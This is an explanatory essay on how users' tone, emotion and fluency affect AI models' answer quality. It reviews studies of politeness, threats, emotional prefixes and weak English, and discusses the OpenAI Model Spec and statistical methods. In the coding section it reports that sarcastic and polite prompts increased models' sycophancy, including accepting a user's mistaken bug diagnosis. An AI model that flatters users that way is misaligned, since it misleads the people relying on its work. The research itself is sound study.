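# Who should make AI models robust to users' tone: developers or users

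## What tone is, and who could correct for it

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use whatever words come to mind when they ask them for facts, advice or writing. The tone of those words can affect how good the answer is. For example, a model may answer a question correctly when a user asks it calmly but get it wrong when the user adds an insult. The company that trains the model, a business that builds a product on it, or the user could correct for this.

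Four users might ask the same question in different ways. A neutral user writes "Can an adult take ibuprofen and paracetamol on the same day?" A rude user adds "Try to be useful for once, you stupid machine" before the question. A distressed user adds "I'm so scared of getting this wrong, please help me" before it. A user with halting English writes "Adult person can take ibuprofen with paracetamol in same day or no?"

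All four users are asking the same question, and for most adults the answer is yes, because the two painkillers work differently. Each has its own daily limit, and people with stomach ulcers or kidney disease should ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking ibuprofen. All four answers should include the yes, the limits and the warning, but the wording can vary. The model can add a sentence of reassurance for the frightened user, use shorter sentences and more common words for the user with halting English, and ignore the insult.

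### Tone, phrasing and prompt fluency

Tone is the attitude or emotion a message conveys, apart from what it asks for. The same request can be polite, rude, threatening, flattering or distressed. Tone is one part of phrasing, which covers everything about how a user writes a request, including its length, layout and sentence order.

Researchers often vary tone by attaching a sentence to a fixed question. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) put "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" before a multiple-choice question to make it very polite, and "I know you are not smart, but try this" to make it very rude. The neutral version had no prefix. Since the question never changes, any steady difference in accuracy must come from the prefix. But the method is somewhat unrealistic, because an angry or frightened person does not usually write one emotional sentence followed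 by a tidy question. The feeling affects the wording of the whole message and which details the person includes. The range from rudeness to politeness that Dobariya and Kumar study also leaves out distress, for example, and they note that tone is a broader concept.

Prompt fluency is how well someone writes a request (a prompt is the text a user sends to the model). Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, break it into five dimensions, which they take from a 1981 scoring guide for essays by learners of English:

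- content: how relevant the text is and how far it develops its ideas
- organization: logical order, coherence and paragraphing
- vocabulary: range, choice of words and idiom
- language use: grammar and sentence construction
- mechanics: spelling, punctuation, capitals and formatting

Each dimension gets a score from 1 to 4. To vary fluency without changing the request, Zhou and colleagues had a model translate real users' Chinese prompts into English, each at several set levels of skill. Human raters gave 100 of the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, so the requests stayed roughly, but not exactly, the same. Fluency and tone can vary separately, since a courteous message may be full of errors.

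Missing information is a different problem from all of these because it has to come from the user, though a model can limit the damage by asking or guessing well. If a user asks for a Valentine's card for her husband and says nothing about him, training can't supply the memories that would make the card personal. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, uses this case and recommends asking what mood she wants and whether she has any memories to include. In another case, the model is given a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and should ask for the name of the drug. OpenAI marks a guess of ibuprofen as a violation. Where a wrong guess would do little harm, as with a question about colleges in "Rochester", the model should pick the likelier city and state the assumption.

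A rough way to tell tone from missing information is to imagine a patient, competent person reading the message. If that person could answer fully despite the insults and misspellings, nothing is missing, and the model should answer as well as it would without them. If the person would have to write back for more information, the message is incomplete. The distinction is not always clear, because the "content" dimension of fluency covers how far a writer develops an idea, and a poorly developed idea may leave out what the reader needs.

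### Quality invariance and accommodation

A good assistant needs both quality invariance and accommodation. Quality invariance means that the accuracy, completeness and effort of an answer stay the same when only the user's tone changes. Effort is the work that goes into an answer, such as reasoning through steps, checking sources or testing code. Accommodation is a desirable change in the manner of an answer, such as greater gentleness or brevity, in response to the user's tone.

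Some mathematics helps to show why they do not conflict. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two ways in which a model's outputs can be consistent across related inputs. Write f for the model, x for a request and g for some way of rewriting the request. The model is invariant under g if

f(g(x)) = f(x),

so that the rewritten request gets the same output. It is equivariant if

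f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)),

so that a change in the input brings a matching change, g′, in the output.

Applied to tone, strict invariance asks too much, since it would forbid the sentence of reassurance. Equivariance asks too little: a model that gave every rude user a shorter and worse answer, in a perfectly regular way, would satisfy it. The solution is to separate the quality of an answer from its manner. If q measures quality and g changes only the tone, quality invariance requires

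q(f(g(x))) = q(f(x)),

while the manner of the answer remains free to follow the user.

The framework of Pres and colleagues allows for this. It scores a pair of answers 0 if related requests received suitably related answers and −1 if they did not, and the researcher decides what "suitably related" means. For sycophancy, a model's habit of shifting its answers toward the user's opinions, they require the answers to have the same meaning but not the same wording. For tone, the requirement could be that both answers are equally correct, complete and well worked out. Because the score only compares answers, a model that answers everyone equally badly passes. Pres and colleagues also warn that a model could become consistent by being too cautious to ever contradict itself. A test of quality invariance therefore has to report how good the answers are as well as how similar. Pres and colleagues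 do not want language models to be perfectly consistent; they target specific inconsistencies that do harm.

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec draws a similar line. On objective questions, the factual parts of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, but the style may. The default is a professional manner, though a user who opens with a long, cheerful "yo" should get a casual reply. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a replacement on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version drops most of the detailed style guidance and lets style adapt to what people prefer. It keeps a stronger default of approaching questions objectively. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they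 want to hear.

### Hard cases

The line between quality and manner is easy to draw for the painkiller question. Other messages put more strain on it.

A parent types "my daughter swallowed a button battery what do i do". The right answer is short and begins by telling the parent to take her to an emergency department now and not to make her vomit. A nursing student who calmly asks what parents should do should get the same instructions, perhaps with an explanation of how the battery burns the throat. The parent's answer is no worse for omitting that explanation, because completeness depends on what the reader has to do next. Omitting the warning about vomiting would make the answer worse, even though a short answer suits a panicked parent.

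One example in the October 2025 Model Spec concerns a person whose father died the year before and whose friends seem tired of hearing about it. OpenAI's recommended answer acknowledges the loss and suggests a support group, a therapist, a journal or a project in the father's memory. The answer it marks as a violation gives much of the same practical advice, including therapy and journaling, but tells the user that the friends probably are tired of it and that the choice is to dwell on it or move forward. OpenAI faults this answer for ignoring the user's emotional state. That criticism is right, because comfort is a large part of what this user came for, and so the answer's tone is part of its quality. The model still shouldn't tell a grieving person something false, and the Model Spec also rules out white lies meant to make someone feel better.

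**A curt expert.** A doctor types "warfarin + fluconazole, inr?" and wants one line saying that the combination raises the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, so the doctor should reduce the dose or check the INR within days. An explanation of what warfarin does would waste the doctor's time. But a hurried patient who has both drugs could type the same words. Curtness is decent evidence that someone wants a short answer, but poor evidence that they know the subject. A sensible short answer drops the background and keeps whatever would change the reader's decision, here the risk of bleeding. The model should put as much effort into a short answer as into a long one. One way to check this is to ask for the full version afterwards and see whether it is as good as the one a polite user would have received at the start.

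One of the threatening prefixes that Dobariya and Kumar tested is "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The threat is aimed at the software and has no bearing on the exam question that follows. A different user might ask how much of a certain drug is fatal and add that his brother will be sorry tonight. That message also sounds angry, but it reveals a possible purpose that changes what a responsible answer would be. Quality invariance does not entitle this second user to the ordinary answer, because more than the tone has changed. The same is true of a message that suggests the writer may harm themselves. The two kinds of threat are hard to tell apart in practice, and a model that treats every hostile message as dangerous will fail many people who are merely annoyed.

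What separates these cases is whether the tone is evidence about something the answer depends on. Where it is, a good reader uses it.

Accommodation can also go wrong when the message carries no strong emotion. Zhou and colleagues point out that models tend to adapt to a user's style, which is a disadvantage when the user wants help with writing. Someone who asks in weak English for an email to an employer wants a good email. Matching the user's vocabulary may help when explaining something to them, but in the email it reproduces the weak English they wanted to avoid.

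### Developers, deployers and users

Three parties could correct for tone. The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google; European Union law calls it the provider. The deployer is the business or institution that builds a product or service on someone else's model, such as a bank with a customer chat window. The user is the person who types the request.

The developer's main tool is post-training. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. The resulting model can continue a question with more questions as easily as with an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, using example answers to imitate and scores that reward better answers. The usual methods score each request separately, as Pres and colleagues stress, so they don't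 compare the answer to a polite request with the answer to the same request made rudely. Consistency training adds that comparison.

The deployer's main tool is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A bank might write, "Give hostile customers the same complete answer as friendly ones." These instructions do not change the model's weights, so their effect lasts only while they are in place.

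| Party | Where it can make a correction | Whom the correction reaches | OpenAI's word for the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Post-training | Everyone who uses the model | OpenAI |
| Deployer | System prompt, rewriting of messages before they reach the model, forms that ask for missing details | Users of one product | Developer |
| User | Wording of the request, with or without usage guidance (advice on how to phrase requests) | That user | User |

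The terms in the last column are easy to misread. In the October 2025 Model Spec, a "developer" is a customer of OpenAI's API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to the model. That customer is normally a deployer, so when OpenAI gives "developers" wide freedom to shape the model's behavior, it means the businesses that buy access, not itself. OpenAI also reserves "system message" for instructions that it adds itself and calls a customer's instructions a "developer message", so the bank's system prompt would be a developer message.

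One person or organization can fill more than one role. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, because it trains the models and runs the product. A programmer who uses the API for a private project is both deployer and user.

The parties also differ in authority. OpenAI ranks its own rules above the instructions of deployers (its API customers), and deployers' instructions above those of users. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. The ranking limits what users can correct. If a deployer has told the model to keep every answer under fifty words, the model will follow that instruction even when a user politely asks for a thorough explanation. Since users usually cannot see the deployer's instructions, the user may never find out why the answer was short.

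Writing a rule also does not by itself correct a model's behavior. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target it can train and evaluate its models against, and acknowledges that they do not yet fully reflect it.

### Measuring the effect

The simplest measure is the tone gap. A researcher puts the same questions to a model in several tones, records the accuracy A(t) for each tone t, and subtracts the lowest from the highest:

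tone gap = max A(t) − min A(t).

A tone gap describes a model. It does not show who loses by it, because that depends on how people actually write. A model could fail badly on death threats and cost the public almost nothing, since few people send any. For a particular group of users, let p(t) be the share of the group's messages in tone t. The group's expected loss, measured against neutral wording, is

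expected loss = Σ p(t) × [A(neutral) − A(t)],

where Σ means adding up over all the tones.

ChatGPT-5-nano, one of the models that Dobariya and Kumar tested, answered 82.4% of questions correctly in a neutral tone and 78.0% in a very rude one, a drop of 4.4 percentage points. If a group is very rude in 10% of its messages and neutral in the rest, its expected accuracy falls by 0.10 × 4.4 = 0.44 points, or 44 extra wrong answers in every 10,000. For a group that is very rude in half its messages, the same model's expected accuracy falls by 0.50 × 4.4 = 2.2 points, or 220 extra wrong answers in every 10,000, five times as many.

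If both groups were equally rude, they would lose equally, and the problem would be reliability rather than unfairness between them. A loss can also be negative, because some models do better with a tone other than neutral. The calculation assumes that a tone has the same effect whoever uses it and that the test questions resemble those the group asks. The formula would work equally well with ratings of completeness instead of accuracy, provided that the raters ignore the manner of the answer.

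The tone gap needs more caution than the expected loss because it compares the best and worst results, which tend to be the luckiest and unluckiest measurements. Suppose a model is exactly 80% accurate in every tone, so the true gap is zero, and a researcher tests each tone on a separate random set of 570 questions. Each result would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1.9 points with two tones, 3.9 with five, and 4.5 with seven.

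Adding a tone can also widen the gap because the new tone may really be worse than the others, and it can never narrow the gap. ChatGPT-5-nano had a gap of 4.4 points across the five tones from very polite to very rude, and about 11 points when flattery and threats were included. Two studies that tested different numbers of tones can therefore report very different gaps for the same model.

Asking the same questions in every tone and repeating the test both reduce noise. Using the same questions removes much of it, because a hard question lowers the results for every tone. Dobariya and Kumar did both, with ten runs per tone, and then compared each tone with neutral, using a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. For the older model ChatGPT-4o, the gap across seven tones was about 2 points, and only the threatening tone was reliably different from neutral.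 Repeated runs don't test whether the result would hold for other questions, which takes a larger and more varied set. A researcher who still wants a single best-minus-worst figure can use half of the questions to find the best and worst tones and the other half to measure the gap between them, so that lucky results in the first half don't inflate the figure.

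## How much tone changes the quality of answers

In most experiments, changing the tone changes a model's accuracy by less than three percentage points, and the best tone differs between models. A few small, cheap models lose more than ten points when the user adds flattery or a threat. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and much of it from models that newer ones have replaced.

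### The first experiments and a failed rerun

Yin and colleagues published an early test in 2024, with prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese. According to the figures Dobariya and Kumar quote from it, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B made more mistakes on multiple-choice questions when the prompt was very rude. The rudest version included the line "Answer this question you scumbag!"

GPT-4 showed no such pattern, scoring 76.5% at the rudest of eight levels and 75.8% at the politest. Its lowest score, 73.9%, and its highest, 79.1%, came from neighboring levels, the third and fourth from the rude end. If politeness drove accuracy, neighboring levels should give similar scores, so chance or some other feature of the wording probably explains most of that range.

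In October 2025, Dobariya and Kumar reported the opposite of what Yin found for the older models. They had ChatGPT's research tool write 50 questions in mathematics, history and science, put a prefix in one of five tones before each, and told ChatGPT-4o to reply with only the letter of the answer. Average accuracy over ten runs rose steadily from the very polite prompts to the very rude ones, by a total of four percentage points, or two questions out of 50.

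Dobariya and Kumar ran the 50 questions through ChatGPT-4o again in February 2026 as part of a larger study, and accuracy no longer rose as the prompts got ruder.

| ChatGPT-4o, 50 questions, accuracy (%) | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published October 2025 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| Rerun February 2026 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

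The advantage of very rude prompts over very polite ones fell from 4.0 points to 0.4, which is equivalent to a fifth of one question. Neutral prompts, which had ranked in the middle, now scored lowest.

The two rounds produced contradictory results, both statistically significant. In the first round, very polite prompts did worse than neutral ones, with a p-value of 0.0024. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one.) In the second round, very polite prompts did better than neutral ones (p = 0.023). OpenAI may have altered the model in between, but a user who started insulting ChatGPT-4o after reading the first paper would still have gained almost nothing by February.

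### What ten runs can show

The contradiction is less surprising given what the tests measured. Dobariya and Kumar asked the same 50 questions ten times in each tone and treated the ten scores as their sample. Language models pick their words partly at random, so scores vary a little between runs, and repeating the test ten times shows how much. In the first study, every very polite run scored between 80% and 82%, and every very rude run between 82% and 86%, because ChatGPT-4o gave nearly the same answers each time. Ten nearly identical runs per tone yield a tiny p-value, but they contain little more information than a single run.

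A reader wants to know whether rudeness would help on other questions, and for that the sample is the 50 questions. Suppose that a change of tone makes F out of N questions switch between right and wrong. The standard error of the difference in accuracy, which is its typical chance variation from one set of questions to another, is then roughly

standard error ≈ √F / N.

In the simplest case behind the first result, two questions switch, and both become right under the rude prompt. The standard error is then √2 / 50, or 2.8 points. Researchers usually take a difference seriously only when it is about twice its standard error, and the 4.0-point difference is only 1.4 times as large. Even if tone made no difference on average, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, so two switches would go the same way half the time, as two tossed coins do. If more questions had switched, some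 in each direction, the evidence would be even weaker.

### Tests with more questions

In their 2026 study, Dobariya and Kumar took ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, for a total of 570. They added flattering and threatening prefixes to the questions and tested four models, again asking for only the letter of each answer.

| Accuracy (%), 570 questions | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
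|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80.8 | 78.1 | 89.8 | 60.5 |
| Very polite | 81.0 | 80.3 | 90.0 | 72.6 |
| Polite | 81.0 | 81.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 |
| Neutral | 81.3 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 70.9 |
| Rude | 81.0 | 79.8 | 90.3 | 72.5 |
| Very rude | 81.2 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 67.0 |
| Threatening | 79.3 | 71.2 | 90.7 | 64.2 |
| Tone gap (points) | 2.1 | 11.1 | 1.3 | 12.5 |

Neutral prompts worked best for the two OpenAI models, polite prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and threats for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two models with large gaps between tones are the cheaper, weaker ones in their model families.

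The statistical evidence is strongest for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. This model gave the same answers on every run, so Dobariya and Kumar had to compare the tones question by question instead of using variation between runs. It scored 10.4 points lower with flattery than with neutral prompts, 6.7 points lower with threats and 3.9 points lower with very rude prompts. All three differences remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

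For the other models they again treated runs as the sample, but the formula above gives a rough idea of which results would hold for new questions. Threats lowered ChatGPT-5-nano's score by 11.1 points. Even if 30% of the 570 questions had switched, the standard error would be only 2.3 points, so this loss is very unlikely to be due to chance. Threats also lowered ChatGPT-4o's score by 2.1 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 1.3, but we could distinguish these changes from chance only if fewer than about 36 questions had switched for ChatGPT-4o and fewer than about 15 for Gemini. Both results could easily disappear with another set of questions.

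The measured effect of tone depends heavily on the choice of questions. ChatGPT-5-nano scored above 99% in every tone on the easier 50-question set, which left almost no room for a gap to show, but it lost 11 points on harder questions. This weakens Dobariya and Kumar's suggestion that more advanced models may be impervious to tone. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did best on the 50 questions when the prompt was very rude (92%) and worst when it was neutral (84%), but on the 570 questions it did worse with very rude prompts than with neutral ones.

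The ranking of tones also changed when the questions stayed the same. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) reused the 570 questions with new prefixes and a system prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, and the gaps narrowed to between 0.8 and 3.0 points. Neutral went from the best tone to the worst for ChatGPT-4o, and from the worst to the best for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neutral prompts had no prefix in the first study but had a sentence of instructions in the second, so "neutral" did not mean the same thing in both. Claims that a model answers best when addressed in a certain tone need to hold under changes like these, and so far they have not.

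To explain the differences between models, Dobariya and Kumar suggest that a prompt's tone affects how much reasoning a model does, and that ChatGPT-5-nano may treat threats as attempts to make it break its safety rules, which would divert effort from the question. They call this explanation speculative because outsiders cannot inspect how these models work.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used a better design for judging whether results extend to new questions. It tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions in six subjects, with a very polite, a neutral and a very rude version of each question. It also used ten runs, but averaged the runs for each question before calculating the uncertainty across questions.

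Only 4 of the 54 comparisons that Cai and colleagues made within academic subjects were statistically significant, and about three would be even if tone had no effect. The largest differences were in philosophy, where neutral prompts beat very rude ones by 3.2 points for Llama 4 Scout and 3.1 for GPT-4o mini. When they pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, no difference exceeded 2 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect in any comparison.

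Rudeness may still make answers slightly worse. Very rude prompts did worse in 27 of the 36 comparisons that included them and better in only 5. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because each very rude score appears in two comparisons, so a score that is low by chance counts twice. The results are consistent with a drop of about one point, but also with almost no drop.

### Emotional prefixes

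Politeness is only one kind of tone. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested prompts expressing happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust and anger. Before each question, they added a short sentence written by GPT-4o, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" The questions came from six test sets covering school mathematics, general reasoning, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense and social situations. The main models were Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

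Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On school mathematics, for example, DeepSeek scored 95.0% without a prefix and between 94.6% and 95.4% with prefixes expressing the six emotions. The largest loss from an emotional prefix on that test was 1.8 points, when GPT-OSS, an additional model, received an angry one.

Zhao and colleagues then looked for conditions that might produce a larger effect. On medical questions, they strengthened "I am afraid" to "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", and found only slight further changes in either direction. They also asked four graduate students to write emotional sentences. On 219 medical questions, Qwen3-14B did about as well with the students' sentences as with those written by GPT-4o.

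The effect varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. This is probably because these questions are about what people feel and intend, so a model can treat the user's emotion as part of the problem. An emotional sentence before an arithmetic question is easier to recognize as irrelevant.

### Three languages and a different measure of quality

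Multiple-choice tests cannot show whether tone affects the quality of an explanation. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 written responses from five models to prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. The prompts ranged from friendly and deferential to condescending, and included plain commands such as "Explain quantum entanglement." Some prompts followed a polite conversation, some followed a rude one, and some had no conversation before them.

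Mehta and colleagues report that politeness improves quality by up to 11%. Their quality score averages eight automatic measures of the text, including grammar, readability, conciseness and the similarity of neighboring sentences. None of them measures whether the answer is true, so a fluent but false explanation of quantum entanglement could score well.

The paper's statistical analysis also supports a weaker conclusion than the headline figure suggests. The kind of politeness in the prompt had no significant effect in English or Hindi. It did in Spanish, but responses to blunt and challenging prompts scored higher there than responses to friendly ones. In English, the tone of the earlier conversation mattered more. Responses scored 0.030 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, after a polite conversation than after a rude one. One of the eight measures is how closely a response resembles the user's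 earlier messages, so a model that answers properly after a string of insults may score lower for it.

The experiment is still valuable because it uses conversations. Most other tests add one sentence to a single question, but an angry user has often been angry for several messages. Whether a rude conversation makes later answers less accurate is still unknown.

### Computer code

Code allows a more demanding test than multiple-choice questions, because the model has to write a working program and a computer can check it. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) about 1,000 programming puzzles and 485 repairs to real software. They put different kinds of persuasion before each task, including flattery, an appeal to friendship, an offer of public credit and a threat. The threat told the model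 that the user would be watching it and warned of "some very negative consequences for you" if the work fell short. Counting repeated runs, they collected about 180,000 programs.

On the puzzles, threats led to fewer correct programs and more security warnings from an automatic checker than a neutral request did. A second threatening version had the same effects. Both effects were small, and the type of persuasion explained about 1.5% of the variation in correctness not explained by other factors. Flattery and appeals to friendship had no significant effect on correctness. Those prefixes were also several sentences long, so length is unlikely to explain the threats' effects.

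On the software repairs, no type of persuasion had a significant effect on correctness. These results varied much more from run to run, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The five models are also modest by current standards. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, often failed to produce valid code for the repairs, whatever the tone.

*Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior* (Jagannathan and Mirchandani, 2026), a Google study, included a stronger model. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.5 and CodeGemma with neutral, polite, rude, sarcastic and threatening prompts, and scored correctness from 1 to 10. Neutral prompts scored highest, averaging 5.88. Sarcasm lowered the score by 9.0%, politeness by 4.7% and threats by 1.5%.

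These are relative changes, so they are not comparable with the percentage points in the tests above. On the ten-point scale, sarcasm lowered scores by about 0.5 points, politeness by 0.3 and threats by 0.1. The averages also combine a leading model with a much weaker one, CodeGemma, so a large drop in one of the three models could explain most of the average drop.

The two coding studies differ on which tone does harm. Deaconu and colleagues found the clearest losses with threats. Jagannathan and Mirchandani found that threats caused the smallest of three losses and politeness a larger one. They also found that sycophancy rose by 82.5% with sarcastic prompts and 36.4% with polite ones, while threats made the models 52.9% more defensive. Sycophancy could be one way tone affects code, since a sycophantic assistant might accept a user's mistaken diagnosis of a bug.

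### Tone compared with ordinary rewording

A gap of two or three points means little unless we know how much accuracy changes when a prompt is reworded in the same tone. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), which introduced a harder version of MMLU, tested models with 24 different but reasonable prompts. Scores on the original MMLU typically varied by 4 to 5 points, and by 11 for one model. Scores on the harder version typically varied by about 2 points, and by 3.7 at most. The tone gaps of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are no larger than these variations, though comparing 24 prompts will naturally produce a wider range than comparing seven.

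Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of adding emotion to school mathematics questions. Adding an emotional sentence before, inside or after the question changed accuracy very little. Rewriting the question itself lowered accuracy for every model and every emotion, with the worst rewrites lowering it by more than 7 points for Qwen3 and Llama 3.3. Some of that loss may come from rewrites that garbled the problem rather than from a weakness in the models. But it also suggests that tests using only an added prefix may understate the effect of real emotion, which changes the wording of the whole message.

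Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, separated tone from wording more carefully and used some of the newest models tested for tone. They wrote three versions of the prompt at each of five levels, from rude to extremely deferential. The models rated how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, rather than answering questions. Zhang and Li measured how well the ratings agreed with those of human assessors using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

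| Model | Kappa, neutral prompt | Change when rude | Change when deferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.374 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.497 | +0.011 | −0.012 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.445 | −0.023 | −0.006 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.430 | +0.054 | +0.053 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.327 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.434 | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.486 | −0.008 | −0.004 |
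| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.441 | +0.013 | −0.047 |

For five of the eight models, the choice among three prompts of the same tone made more difference than the tone did. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, one of the three deferential prompts cut agreement from 0.45 to 0.27, and the other two did not. A researcher who used only that prompt would have reported that excessive politeness badly harms the model.

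DeepSeek V4 Flash is the one clear case of sensitivity to tone. Zhang and Li found that it rates too generously when the prompt is neutral. Extreme rudeness and extreme deference both made it stricter, which increased its agreement with the human assessors. If the assessors had been more lenient than the model, the same shift would have reduced agreement.

This could explain why some studies find that rudeness helps and others find that it hurts, at least when a model is grading something. The explanation fits multiple-choice questions less well, because they have one right answer however strict the model is.

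### Tone and the length of answers

Accuracy is only part of quality. Kumar and Dobariya also measured the length of answers in tokens, the words and parts of words that models produce and companies charge for, and found that length varied far more than accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's answers averaged 2,195 tokens after the polite prefix and 1,222 after the neutral one, which is 44.3% fewer. The corresponding differences were 23.2% for ChatGPT-4o, 23.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13.1% for ChatGPT-5-nano.

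Tone may not be the cause, because several of the prefixes also contain instructions about how to answer, and a model may write less because it was told to. The rude prefix forbids "any extra text", the very rude one rules out "useless commentary", and the threatening one requires an instant answer. The neutral prefix limits the answer to a single letter, while the polite one includes an instruction to read the question carefully.

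Two of the prefixes, the flattering one and the very polite one, contain no such request. Answers to those two differed in length by less than 4% for every model. But both are friendly, and every hostile prefix mentions speed or length. The 44.3% figure is therefore an upper limit on the combined effect of tone and instructions, and we don't know how much of it comes from tone.

Longer answers were not consistently better, either. ChatGPT-4o's answers to rude prompts were its shortest and most accurate. Zhang and Li found that Gemini 3.1 Pro used 120% more reasoning tokens for rude prompts than for neutral ones, yet its judgments matched the human assessors' least closely. At per-token prices, the rude prompts would have cost more and produced slightly worse results.

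### What an average near zero hides

If rudeness changes 5% of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, its average accuracy stays the same and the tone gap is zero. But the user's tone has changed whether one answer in ten is correct. Such a model often violates quality invariance, which requires the quality of each answer to stay the same when the tone changes.

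In Kumar and Dobariya's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered 88.2% of questions correctly after the neutral prefix and 85.3% after the rude one, a net loss of 17 questions out of 570. Kumar and Dobariya counted 25 questions that the model got right with the neutral prefix and wrong with the rude one, so about 8 others must have gone the opposite way. In total, about 33 answers changed between right and wrong, nearly twice the net loss.

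One of the 25 cases was a physics problem about an object launched from a moving truck. After the rude prompt, the model answered in 435 tokens with a textbook formula that ignored the truck's motion. After the neutral prefix, it used over 10,000 tokens and answered correctly. Another case was a business ethics question with a part missing. After the rude prompt, the model's answer was "cannot be determined", but with the neutral prefix it guessed what was probably missing and chose the right option. In about 20 of the 25 cases, according to Kumar and Dobariya, the model chose a plausible but wrong option, often because it took a shortcut in its reasoning.

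Random variation cannot explain these changes, because this model gave identical answers on every run. The rude prefix told the model not to give extra text, and that wording could explain them. A fair test would also count how many answers change when a researcher swaps one neutral prefix for another. If that number were also about 33, the rude tone would have no additional effect.

Averages over subjects can hide differences in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a tone gap of only 1.3 points across all 570 questions, but Dobariya and Kumar found gaps of 18 to 23 points in the subjects where it was most sensitive to tone, which included law, formal logic and physics. Each subject had only ten questions, so a 20-point gap is a difference of two questions, and these figures justify little more than repeating the test with a larger set.

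Zhao and colleagues found better evidence that the changes are not pure noise. They recorded which of the six emotional prefixes led to a correct answer on each training question, then trained a small program to predict the best prefix from the question's content. On new questions, the program's choices did at least as well as the average fixed emotion in all five test sets, and often better. If the effects of emotion on single questions were random, there would have been no pattern to learn. The gains were modest, however, so most of the variation remains unpredictable, and a user has no practical way to know which emotion would suit a given question.

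### What size of effect to assume

None of these experiments covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes that the link between tone and quality is not stable across model generations, which is a reason not to apply any single figure to a new model.

Ordinary politeness or rudeness probably changes a strong current model's accuracy on questions with definite answers by zero to three percentage points. The direction is uncertain, but rudeness is somewhat more likely to lower accuracy slightly than to raise it. Threats or heavy flattery could take about ten points off the accuracy of a small, cheap model that answers without reasoning first. Effects could also be larger for advice, long explanations and long conversations, where hardly anyone has measured accuracy.

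How much this affects people depends on how they write. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts 250,000 conversations by the user's manner toward the AI. It labels 81.5% of them blunt (terse, with no softening), 11.6% neutral, 5.6% polite, 0.9% rude and 0.4% deferential. Many of the blunt requests probably resemble what experimenters call neutral, a bare question with nothing added, so the typical user has little to gain from changing tone.

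If rudeness lowers accuracy by three percentage points and 0.9% of messages are rude, the expected loss across all users is 0.009 × 3 = 0.027 points, or about 3 extra wrong answers per 10,000. The five labels do not include distress or weak English, so the same calculation is not possible for people who write in those ways.

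## The cost to people writing in a second language or with less schooling

People who write in weaker English tend to get slightly worse answers than fluent writers who want the same thing. On questions with definite answers, accuracy drops by about one percentage point for advanced speakers and probably more for beginners. Some models have done much worse when the prompt also stated that the user was foreign or had little schooling, though the largest drops were in models released in 2024.

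### Requests for help with writing

The most detailed evidence comes from FABLE, a dataset of translated prompts that Zhou and colleagues built to study prompt fluency. They began with real messages to chatbots and kept those asking for help with writing, such as emails, summaries, translations and stories. Each Chinese request was translated into up to 14 English versions, with different levels of the five dimensions of fluency. After discarding faulty translations, they had 190,911 English prompts.

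The lowest-level version of one request begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", and the highest-level version is in correct, natural English. Both ask for a reply email of about 120 words that introduces Chinese food and recommends a dish.

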